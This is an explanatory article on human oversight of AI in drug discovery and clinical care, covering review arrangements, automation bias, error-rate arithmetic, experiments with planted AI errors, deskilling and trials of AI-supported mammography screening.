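# Human oversight of AI in drug discovery and medical decisions

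## What human review of medical AI consists of

Human oversight of medical AI means all the ways people supervise AI systems in drug development and health care. It includes design choices, a hospital's decision to install a system, a clinician's check of its advice about one patient, and monitoring after launch. The best-known form is the human in the loop, in which a person must act before an AI output takes effect. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs in this way, but it describes the safeguard as flawed.

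The term "human in the loop" covers very different kinds of review. It applies to a doctor who reads a scan herself and then compares her answer with the software's, and also to one who clicks "approve" on the eightieth prescription of the afternoon. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional body for specialists in health information systems, calls the idea "widely endorsed but poorly defined" in its *Proposed Policy Positions*. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) argues that in health care, having a human in the loop reassures people more than it protects them.

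### Where an AI output becomes a decision

This example uses an invented drug, a daily tablet that slows scarring of the lungs, and an invented patient, Helen, who is 67 and gets short of breath on the stairs.

The first decision that matters to a patient comes years before she falls ill. At a drug company, a model ranks several thousand candidate molecules by how well it predicts they will bind to a protein that drives scarring. The chemists have the budget to make forty. The ranking becomes a decision when they order the top forty and drop the rest. Later, for the clinical trial, software searches hospital records for people who meet the entry criteria. A trial nurse telephones the people on the software's list, but nobody contacts those it left out.

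An AI tool marks faint scarring at the base of both lungs on Helen's chest scan, and a radiologist decides whether to include the finding in the report. The tool is a form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient. AMIA also counts tools that patients use themselves, such as symptom checkers. If the radiologist rejects or changes the finding, that is an override.

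Helen's lung specialist prescribes the tablet. When a prescription runs out, software may renew it instead of only giving advice. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot in which Utah lets a company called Doctronic use an AI agent to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. The plan is to move in stages towards an autonomous system, meaning one whose output takes effect without a person reviewing that case first. Some cases still go to a doctor, which is called escalation. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a built-in rule, the patient or the pharmacist can trigger an escalation.

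Helen's insurer also has to decide whether to pay. Its software compares her records with its coverage policy and marks the request as meeting or failing the policy. That result becomes a decision when the insurer sends the letter.

Helen can dispute the letter and ask for a second reading of her scan, but she cannot dispute the choice of molecule, because she will never hear of the ones the chemists dropped. The reviewers face a similar limit. A chemist who checks the top forty molecules, or a nurse who checks the names on a list, examines only what the software put forward, and the worst mistake may be in what it left out. Automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestions, leads people both to follow wrong advice and to miss what the machine did not flag. The compliance guide *The EU AI Act* distinguishes it from confirmation bias, in which clinicians favour the AI's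 conclusion when it matches their own first impression and dismiss it when it does not, so the tool does not change their minds.

### When the reviewer looks

A person can review an AI output before or after it takes effect, review a sample of outputs, or review no individual cases. These arrangements differ mainly in what the reviewer can still undo.

*Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) uses "human in the loop" for review before the system acts and "human on the loop" for review afterwards. The Utah agreement provides for both. A physician reviews each of the first 250 patients' renewals before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision in retrospect. If Helen were patient 200, a doctor could stop a bad renewal before she took the drug. If she were patient 600, the doctor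 might find the mistake when she was already taking it. Later review therefore protects her only if someone can still correct the error. It does more for subsequent patients, because physicians who read every case learn how often the system fails and in which cases.

Reviewing a sample of cases takes less time than reviewing all of them, but it can easily miss rare errors. Suppose a system makes ten serious mistakes in 1,000 renewals, and each renewal has a 5% chance of being reviewed. The chance that reviewers see none of the ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A hospital can improve on this by sending reviewers the cases that the system marks as uncertain, but they still won't see the mistakes that the system makes with confidence.

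When nobody routinely reviews individual cases, people still set the criteria for escalation, handle the cases that escalate, and monitor what happens to patients. Poursoltan and colleagues call this configuration "automated" and want hospitals to count the human work it still requires. For many uses, they expect review beforehand to remain the right arrangement. A hospital can also start with a silent deployment, in which it logs the tool's outputs without showing them to decision-makers and compares them with what happened to the patients.

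*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, recommends matching the type of check to the clinical risk. An audit afterwards may be enough for administrative tasks, while diagnosis and treatment need stronger control beforehand. The principle is sensible, but administrative decisions can also affect treatment. An insurer's refusal to cover a drug, for example, can keep a patient off it for weeks. *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* (Yu, 2026) lists more factors that should raise the level of protection, including the AI's authority, the potential harm, the urgency, and whether anyone can reverse the decision. By these criteria, the insurer's refusal deserves more than a later audit.

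Companies and regulators like to report the agreement rate from these reviews, meaning the share of cases in which the AI and a reviewing clinician reach the same decision. In the first five months of the Utah pilot, Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A high agreement rate does not establish that the AI is accurate, because the clinician may simply have gone along with it when they agree and may be the one who is wrong when they differ. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI that extracted quality measures from hospital records, in which human error explained nearly half the discrepancies. Sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom a test or reader correctly identifies, is harder to measure because someone has to establish independently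 who has the condition. If 100 patients have scarred lungs and the AI and the radiologist both miss the same 15, they agree on all 100, but each has a sensitivity of 85%.

### The four loops

The radiologist's check on Helen's scan is one of several places where people can steer the tool. AMIA proposes four "loops", drawing on a 2026 article in *NEJM AI*.

- **Design:** clinicians and patients work with developers on what the tool should do and how it should present its output, and they keep giving feedback as it changes.
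- **Clinical:** this is the point of care. It concerns who prompts the software, who receives and interprets the output, how the output appears, and whether the clinician accepts, modifies or overrides it.
- **Governance:** an institution settles which tools go into use and where, who approves them, what evidence they need and which trade-offs are acceptable.
- **Learning:** after launch, someone monitors performance, detects drift (a change in accuracy over time), audits accuracy and equity, manages updates and bears responsibility when the model changes.

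Suppose the scan tool tends to mistake traces of an old pneumonia for progressive scarring. Helen's radiologist knows this and overrides the tool, but this corrects only one report. Unless the people in the learning loop are told about the override, the tool will make the same mistake on other patients' scans, and a less experienced colleague may not catch it.

The loops also span organisations. Under EU law, the company that develops or markets a system is the provider, and the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, is the deployer. The provider is largely responsible for design and the deployer for governance. Learning requires both, since the hospital sees the patients and the company usually controls the model. Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, likewise divides the work between central bodies such as the FDA, the local hospital and the clinician in the room.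 In Price's view, much of it falls to the clinician, and a growing body of research finds that clinicians are poorly prepared for it.

AMIA wrote its scheme for clinical decision support, and it also applies fairly easily to an insurer's software. But a chemist choosing molecules is not making a decision about a patient, and her laboratory has no real counterpart to the clinical loop.

### What a reviewer needs

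In a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen name four conditions that together make a clinician's review a meaningful safeguard. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* says the clinician must know the system, have time to weigh its output, have the authority to dispute its advice, and be able in practice to intervene. Yu calls these conditions "epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness".

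Reviewers need to understand the software as well as the medicine. AMIA notes that clinicians train for years in medicine but not in computation, and it asks at a minimum for openness about a tool's training data, intended use and known limits. According to *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, a 2026 interview study, people overseeing an AI agent that carries out several steps by itself may also need to see what it has already done, what it will do next and when it will stop or ask for help.

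Time is the first requirement for review that a busy clinic fails to meet. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe clinicians who already care for patients at the limits of their time and attention and must now also check software.

A clinician can have the authority to overrule an AI tool while the incentives favour deferring to it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues imagine an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may go through unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify forgoing a biopsy, and she faces liability for a late diagnosis if the tool turns out to be right.

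A reviewer's ability to intervene depends on how the system is set up. Helen's specialist may notice that the software renewed an old dose, but he can help only if he can still stop the order or reach her. Different people may also meet different conditions for oversight. In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, a 2026 study that used the discharge of newborns as its test case, staff who recognised or reported a concern did not necessarily control the final decision, while professionals remained responsible for records that software had drafted.

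The four conditions come from an argument in a commentary and are mainly useful for locating failures, because review stops working if any one is missing. Even when all four are met, an informed and unhurried radiologist still misreads some scans, and only measurement can show how many. Still, the list gives a hospital specific requirements to put in writing. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, another 2026 paper, asks institutions to specify who reviews, at what point, with what information, with what power to reverse the result, and how they record it. A rule that says only "a doctor checks it" partly specifies who reviews and omits the other four items.

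### What the review is for

In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine reasons why a lawmaker might want a person in the loop. Some, such as protecting jobs, have little to do with good decisions, and Crootof and her colleagues suspect that many reviewers are included mainly to show that somebody did something. For a patient like Helen, three purposes matter most: catching errors, keeping someone accountable, and fitting the decision to what she wants.

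People usually think of human review as a way to catch errors, which requires a reviewer with the power to change the result. Even then, review may catch only some of the errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe an automated system that Michigan used to accuse people of unemployment fraud. A later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no human took part, and 44% were wrong when a human reviewed them.

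For answerability, Helen should be able to find out who is responsible for a decision, ask that person to reconsider, hear the reasons and obtain a remedy if the decision harms her. A doctor who signs a hundred AI outputs a day gives her a name but little else. Crootof, Kaminski and Price borrow the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame without having any real power over the outcome, and they note that merely being present may be enough to fill that role. Answerability doesn't always require a reviewer. The Utah agreement makes Doctronic fully responsible for operating its system and leaves injured patients free to seek legal remedies from the company, whether or not a physician reviewed the case.

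The third purpose becomes clear when nobody has made a mistake. Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe software that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions will be available. That is reasonable for most patients, but the estimate is useless for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a physician who knows the patient should see that at once. Similarly, the reading of Helen's scan may be right and the drug may suit her disease, but she may still prefer to do without its side effects. Someone has to ask her, because expertise in reading scans will not reveal her preference.

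Helen can also refuse, but Yu observes that a right to refuse is meaningful only if there is a reasonable alternative. She can hardly contest the software's role in her care if no one has told her about it. Definitions of the human in the loop tend to leave her out. Poursoltan and colleagues, for example, define the "human" as a member of the health system's staff.

An arrangement can therefore serve one purpose well and another badly. A team that audits 1,000 completed renewals may find a dangerous pattern of errors without speaking to a patient. A nurse who spends half an hour with Helen can learn that she does not want the drug, but cannot tell whether the software read her scan correctly. Research has mostly looked at how well the systems perform. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a 2026 review, found that none of the reports it covered empirically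 evaluated accountability or redress after an AI-related error.

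## How often clinicians catch AI errors

Researchers can measure how well review catches errors more directly than they can measure how well it serves its other purposes. They show clinicians AI outputs already known to be right or wrong and record what the clinicians do with them. They have to count both the AI errors that clinicians correct and the correct answers that clinicians change to wrong ones.

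### The arithmetic of review

Let p be the AI's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The errors left after review are those the reviewer let through, p(1 − d), plus those she introduced, (1 − p)f:

final error = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

Without review, the error rate would be p. Review therefore lowers the error rate only if the errors it removes, pd, exceed the errors it adds, (1 − p)f.

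If an AI misreads 100 of 1,000 scans, a radiologist who corrects 40% of its mistakes leaves 60 wrong. If she also wrongly changes 5% of the 900 correct readings, she adds 45 errors. The final error rate would be 10.5%, slightly worse than the AI's 10% alone, even though she caught 40 mistakes.

Now suppose the developer improves the AI until it misreads only 2% of scans, while the radiologist's d and f stay the same. Out of 1,000 scans, she corrects 8 of the AI's 20 mistakes and wrongly changes 49 of its 980 correct readings. The final error rate is 6.1%, three times the AI's own. With these values of d and f, her review reduces errors only if the AI's error rate is above f/(d + f), or about 11%. To reduce errors with the better AI, she would have to wrongly change fewer than about 8 of every 1,000 correct readings.

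The formula assumes that rejecting a wrong AI answer always leads to the right one, which holds when there are only two possible answers. In diagnosis there may be hundreds, and a doctor can rightly reject the AI's suggestion but choose another wrong one, so d should count only the cases that end up right. The formula also weights all errors equally. If the radiologist's 40 catches were cancers and her 45 mistakes each led only to an extra scan, most patients would want her review. A single value of p can also hide differences in error rates between groups of patients.

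*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, an AI error rate of 30%. The table applies the formula to the radiologists' results using that rate.

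| Radiologists | Right when the AI was wrong (d) | Wrong when the AI was right (f) | Final error (AI alone: 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 38.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 35.7% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28.7% |

Only the very experienced radiologists were more accurate than the suggestions, and only slightly. The last column can't be used to predict what happens in a clinic, because the researchers made up the suggestions and no hospital would buy a tool that was wrong 30% of the time. The second column is more worrying. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong.

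### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Hospitals also rely on clinicians to notice when an AI tool stops working. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Their 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its answers so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired the sound of one recording with the picture of another, as a further clue that the system had malfunctioned.

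In the first block, participants were right 81.5% of the time, which was worse than the AI. By the formula, they must have answered incorrectly on at least 9.5% of the cases the AI got right, and on more if they corrected any of its errors. In the second and third blocks, they did better than the AI's 60% and 50%, but worse than physicians did on the same recordings before seeing the AI's advice. In the last block they scored 58.3%, which equals d because every AI answer in that block was wrong. Guessing at random would have scored about 50%.

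Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: the human and the AI together should beat the AI alone, or at least do no worse than the human alone. The first block failed the first standard. The other three blocks met the first standard but failed the second, so the physicians would have done better in those blocks without the AI.

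The experiment also tested a popular remedy that psychologists call cognitive forcing, in which people commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. The idea is that someone who has already thought about a case will treat the AI's answer as a second opinion. Half of the participants answered first and could then revise their answer, while the other half saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. Answering first did not improve accuracy overall, and in the last block the people who did so performed worse, with 52.1% right against 64.6% in the other group.

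The participants' first answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so they often had the right answer and gave it up. Their confidence in themselves dropped by the third block, while their trust in the AI did not clearly drop until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. That was a reasonable inference, because a physician who keeps disagreeing with a system that is right 96% of the time is probably the one making mistakes. The participants went wrong because the figure no longer held and they were not shown that it had changed.

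The 48 "physicians" included 18 final-year medical students and only 11 experienced doctors, although experience made no difference to the main results. A real malfunction would rarely reduce accuracy from 90% to zero within 40 cases. A slower decline might be harder to spot, or it might give a hospital months to find it. Everyone saw the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may also explain part of the drop.

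### Deliberately wrong advice

Unlike the AI in the heart-sound study, which gave one-word answers, a language model also gives its reasons, which might help a doctor spot its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 that gave doctors a fair chance to do so. The 44 physicians, all from Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to judge their output. They had 75 minutes for six written cases, could use conventional references, and could choose whether to look at ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

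Physicians given sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose advice contained planted errors. On a broader score for diagnostic reasoning, the gap was 14 percentage points after adjustment. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the physicians given bad advice got about 62% of the remaining cases right, nearly 30 percentage points below the other group. They resisted the bad advice more often than not, but they could consult a textbook and had more than twelve minutes per case.

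Both groups had the AI, so the trial cannot show whether bad advice is worse than none. However, the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without AI advice. The trial also cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. Sam Ashoo, a physician who writes about medical AI, argues in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (2026) that the training made no difference, but untrained doctors might have done even worse.

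Clinicians do worse when the error is one false statement in a long and mostly sound text. Ashoo describes a study from September 2026 in which junior clinicians looked for hallucinations (fabricated or false statements) in medical information from GPT-4o. They found 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They were no more alert when the stakes for the patient were higher.

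AI errors are hard to catch partly because a proper check takes so much work. A doctor has to confirm that the cited papers exist and contain what the model cites them for, then that the model's interpretation is correct, and then that its conclusion follows and suits this patient. The first step takes a minute or two, but the last amounts to working out the answer again. Ashoo asks what a doctor who does all that has gained from using the AI, and many doctors will not do it. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to software more as its answers become harder to verify, and explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer.

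Warnings may work better than general training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* used much the same design with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw the model's average accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating of the recommendation's likely accuracy. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). Three other language models produced the ratings, so software did part of the checking that would otherwise have fallen to the physician. The warnings helped with errors that people had planted. When a language model makes an error on its own, the other three may miss it too and show a green light. Other ways of dividing the work between clinician and AI may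 do better than either warnings or training.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers catch AI errors with the same skill they would use to do the job unaided, and that skill may fade if the AI usually does the job. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish centres that had introduced such a tool. They looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without it, and compared the three months before the centres introduced it with the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

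A fall of six percentage points is large for such a short time, and the endoscopists were experienced. But the study was observational. It did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and the patients before and after were different. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been busier. The study also cannot show whether the loss would have deepened, levelled off or disappeared with practice. These limits make it a weak basis for estimating how much skill doctors lose, though the result is a good reason to run a randomised study.

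If the effect is real, a reviewer's d can change over time. A hospital might find d satisfactory in the first month and be relying on reviewers with a worse d two years later. The effect would also be a point in favor of cognitive forcing. Schlicker and colleagues, who cite the colonoscopy study, note that forming an independent view first takes longer but may preserve diagnostic skill. Their experiment lasted one session, so it could not have detected that benefit.

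### When the AI is the more accurate party

Most of these experiments planted errors in the AI's advice. But clinicians increasingly work with AI that is right more often than they are, and then f matters more than d.

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost, and one checks the panel's work for consistency. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was 83% accurate on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

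The system and the physicians worked separately, so the study did not measure how well physicians review the system's answers, but its figures indicate how difficult that would be. Suppose that such a physician checks the system's answers to 100 of the hard cases, and that the two make mistakes independently. The AI would be right and the physician wrong in about 53 cases, and the reverse would be true in about 6. So when they disagree and one of them is right, it is the AI about nine times out of ten, or about eight times out of ten for the emergency cases. If both tend to get the same difficult cases wrong, which seems likely, the odds favour the AI even more.

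A physician who overrides such a system whenever her own diagnosis differs will therefore do more harm than good. Her overrides are useful when she knows something the system does not, such as that the medication list is out of date or that the patient told her something that never reached the record. Checking the system's inputs and whether its result fits the patient is a different task from diagnosing the case again.

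Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) illustrates how an override could go wrong. A patient with a blood clot in the lungs improves and then gets worse. The medical team suspects the medication is failing. An AI model given the patient's records correctly points instead to a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. A reviewer who shared the team's suspicion would have had a sensible reason to reject the correct answer.

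Doctors sometimes fail to use better advice from AI. In a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

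Cardiologists showed the same resistance in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, a study of a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. The AI identified every severe case that independent experts had confirmed. Working alone, the cardiologists had misdiagnosed 20.6% in a selected group of patients. Their reports changed little once they could see the AI's answer, and the most experienced cardiologists changed theirs least. They did agree more with one another and finish sooner with the AI's help, so they were not ignoring it entirely.

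Experience helped radiologists resist bad advice in the mammogram experiment, but here it seems to have made cardiologists less willing to take good advice. A doctor who trusts her own judgement will reject more of the AI's wrong answers (a high d) and more of its right ones (a high f). Whether that makes her a good reviewer depends on how often the AI is wrong, which she usually doesn't know. Participants in the heart-sound study had a published accuracy figure, but it misled them. Deferring to the doctor or the AI, whichever is more accurate, is sound only if someone keeps checking that this is still the case.

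### What simulated cases leave out

The scores for MAI-DxO come from a simplified version of medicine. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier version of the test in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 published cases into a kind of interview. The doctor or the AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient and must ask for everything else. A second language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals a finding only in reply to a specific question or test order. If someone orders a test the real patient never had, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result.

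This is much closer to clinical practice than a multiple-choice exam because the AI has to decide what to ask. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. An ordinary language model settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

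The gatekeeper gives clear answers in clinical language, but real patients forget things, leave out what embarrasses them and describe the same pain in different ways. The test charged for each procedure but did not count discomfort, risk or the wait for a result. None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that was not there. This is a serious gap for a tool that might be used on thousands of people with ordinary headaches. The emergency cases in the *Science* paper make the mix of patients more realistic, but EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. A hospital study is planned.

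The comparison also put the doctors at a disadvantage. The 21 physicians in the 2025 version were generalists, mostly in primary care, who would normally have sent such patients to a specialist. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, could not search the internet or ask a colleague, and got 20% right. Physicians tested later, who had reference materials, got 36%. A team of specialists would presumably do better still, but nobody has yet compared the system with one.

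### Whether laboratory tasks exaggerate failure

Defenders of human review can fairly object that nearly all of this evidence comes from artificial tasks. Participants have no patient to examine and cannot harm anyone. They see only one recording or one page of text, while a doctor on a ward also sees the patient's colour, yesterday's blood results and a nurse who suspects a problem. Any of these might expose a wrong suggestion. Researchers also plant errors at rates that no hospital would tolerate.

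*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides some evidence from real clinics that doctors don't simply adopt what a chatbot produces. In this randomised trial, a chatbot called PreA helped prepare patients' consultations with specialists. The researchers compared notes from consultations with and without PreA. A classifier could hardly tell the notes apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, test orders or treatment plans. The paper calls this "compelling evidence" against direct adoption of the chatbot's content.

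It is decent evidence that the doctors were not copying, but it provides little evidence about whether they would have caught a mistake. Nobody planted errors, and the notes would look as similar if the doctors had hardly used the chatbot's assessments or if those assessments matched what they would have written anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also found a sign of over-reliance in a more lifelike setting, where doctors received suggestions while talking to a simulated patient.

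Reviewers probably catch more errors in laboratory studies than they would in the clinic. Participants have time and few interruptions, and they often suspect a trick. Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue, competing demands and time pressure to make oversight harder in practice. High error rates in experiments may also help, because people who see a wrong answer every few minutes have reason to stay alert. A radiologist whose software errs once in 50 scans may go a whole morning without seeing a mistake.

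The objection is strongest against the exact percentages, since real doctors may not catch AI errors at the laboratory rates of 58% or 16%. It is much weaker against the general finding that wrong advice makes clinicians less accurate, which holds across heart sounds, mammograms and written cases, and for students and specialists alike. A hospital measuring the real rate could not ethically plant errors in patients' care, so it would have to wait for the AI to make errors and independently establish the correct answer in every case. If the AI erred 2% of the time, collecting 100 errors would take about 5,000 cases.

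## Ways to divide the work between clinician and AI

If clinicians often miss AI errors, a hospital can divide the work differently. It can use the AI to choose which cases get the most human attention, to draft decisions for a physician to approve, or to warn clinicians of possible mistakes in their own decisions. Researchers have tested the first and third approaches on large numbers of real patients, and the second mainly with actors playing patients.

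### Sorting cases by risk

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Most of the images are normal, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether AI could decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a procedure in which an AI gave each woman's mammograms a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious spots, but the radiologists looked at the images without the marks first. They saw the risk score in every case and made the final decision on whether to call the woman back for more tests.

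The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to standard double reading. The final results in the table come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and the detection and workload figures come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's final screening. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening clears.

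| Outcome | With AI | Double reading | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | Yes (p = 0.0021) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | Yes (p = 0.031) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | No (p = 0.41) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | No (p = 0.88) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | No test reported |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. The trial mainly tested whether using AI would increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The results were consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the procedure stayed within the limit, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

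The gain in sensitivity may overstate the benefit to patients. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which appear between screenings. Radiologists using AI found 338 cancers, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that 82 more appeared later. With double reading, radiologists found 262, and 93 more appeared later. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening would probably have found many of the other additional cancers, and finding them early may help, but some may never have caused harm. Of the 76, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, although Hernström and colleagues report that about half of this increase was high-grade.

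The procedure is weakest when a cancer gets a low score, because only one radiologist reads the images, and that radiologist knows the score and has good reason to expect no cancer. In the interim results for about 40,000 women in the AI group, 208 of the 244 cancers were among the 7% of examinations that scored 10. Radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 examinations that scored 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000.

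Lång and colleagues chose to show the scores partly because they hoped radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. They were deliberately using automation bias, which helps patients as long as the scores are accurate. They also warn that over-reliance could grow if radiologists come to regard the AI as safe.

The trial tested the sorting, the scores and the marks together, so it cannot separate their effects. All the readings took place at one clinic, with one AI system, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. A screening programme with less experienced readers would risk more by dropping the second reader.

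### Referral by confidence threshold

Besides sorting cases, the AI can decide some of them without a human reader. Many systems attach a confidence score to each answer. A hospital can choose a threshold, accept the answers above it and refer the rest to a clinician.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, each either normal or abnormal, and accepts the AI's answer when its confidence is at least 98%. 800 scans meet that threshold, and the AI gets 8 of them wrong. It would get 60 of the other 200 wrong. A radiologist who read all 1,000 would make 24 mistakes on the 800 scans, mostly through lapses of attention, and 20 on the harder 200.

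| Who decides | Errors in 800 confident cases | Errors in 200 uncertain cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 8 | 60 | 68 |
| Radiologist alone | 24 | 20 | 44 |
| AI if confident, otherwise radiologist | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| The same, after a change of scanner | 40 | 20 | 60 |

Referral produces the fewest errors at first because the AI and the radiologist each handle the cases they are better at. The radiologist also reads only a fifth of the scans.

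Then the hospital buys a new scanner, whose images differ slightly from those the AI learned from. The AI still reports at least 98% confidence on 800 scans but now gets 40 of them wrong. Total errors rise to 60, more than the radiologist would make alone. Nobody in the reading room has reason to notice, because the 200 scans that reach the radiologist are no different from before. Raising the threshold to 99% won't help if the AI reports 99.9% confidence in its new mistakes. The confidence figure comes from the same model as the answer, so whatever makes the answer wrong can also make the confidence figure wrong. Someone has to read some of the high-confidence scans to discover the problem.

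German screening centres have used AI thresholds to sort mammograms while radiologists still read every case. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. It also selected those it rated highly suspicious and showed an alert if a radiologist had judged one of them unsuspicious.

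In the group screened with AI, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal, but radiologists still found cancer in 20 of these women. That is about one error per 7,700 examinations, not counting any cancers the radiologists also missed. In more than half of the group's examinations, only one of the two radiologists used the software, so a radiologist who had not seen the tag may have found some of the 20 cancers.

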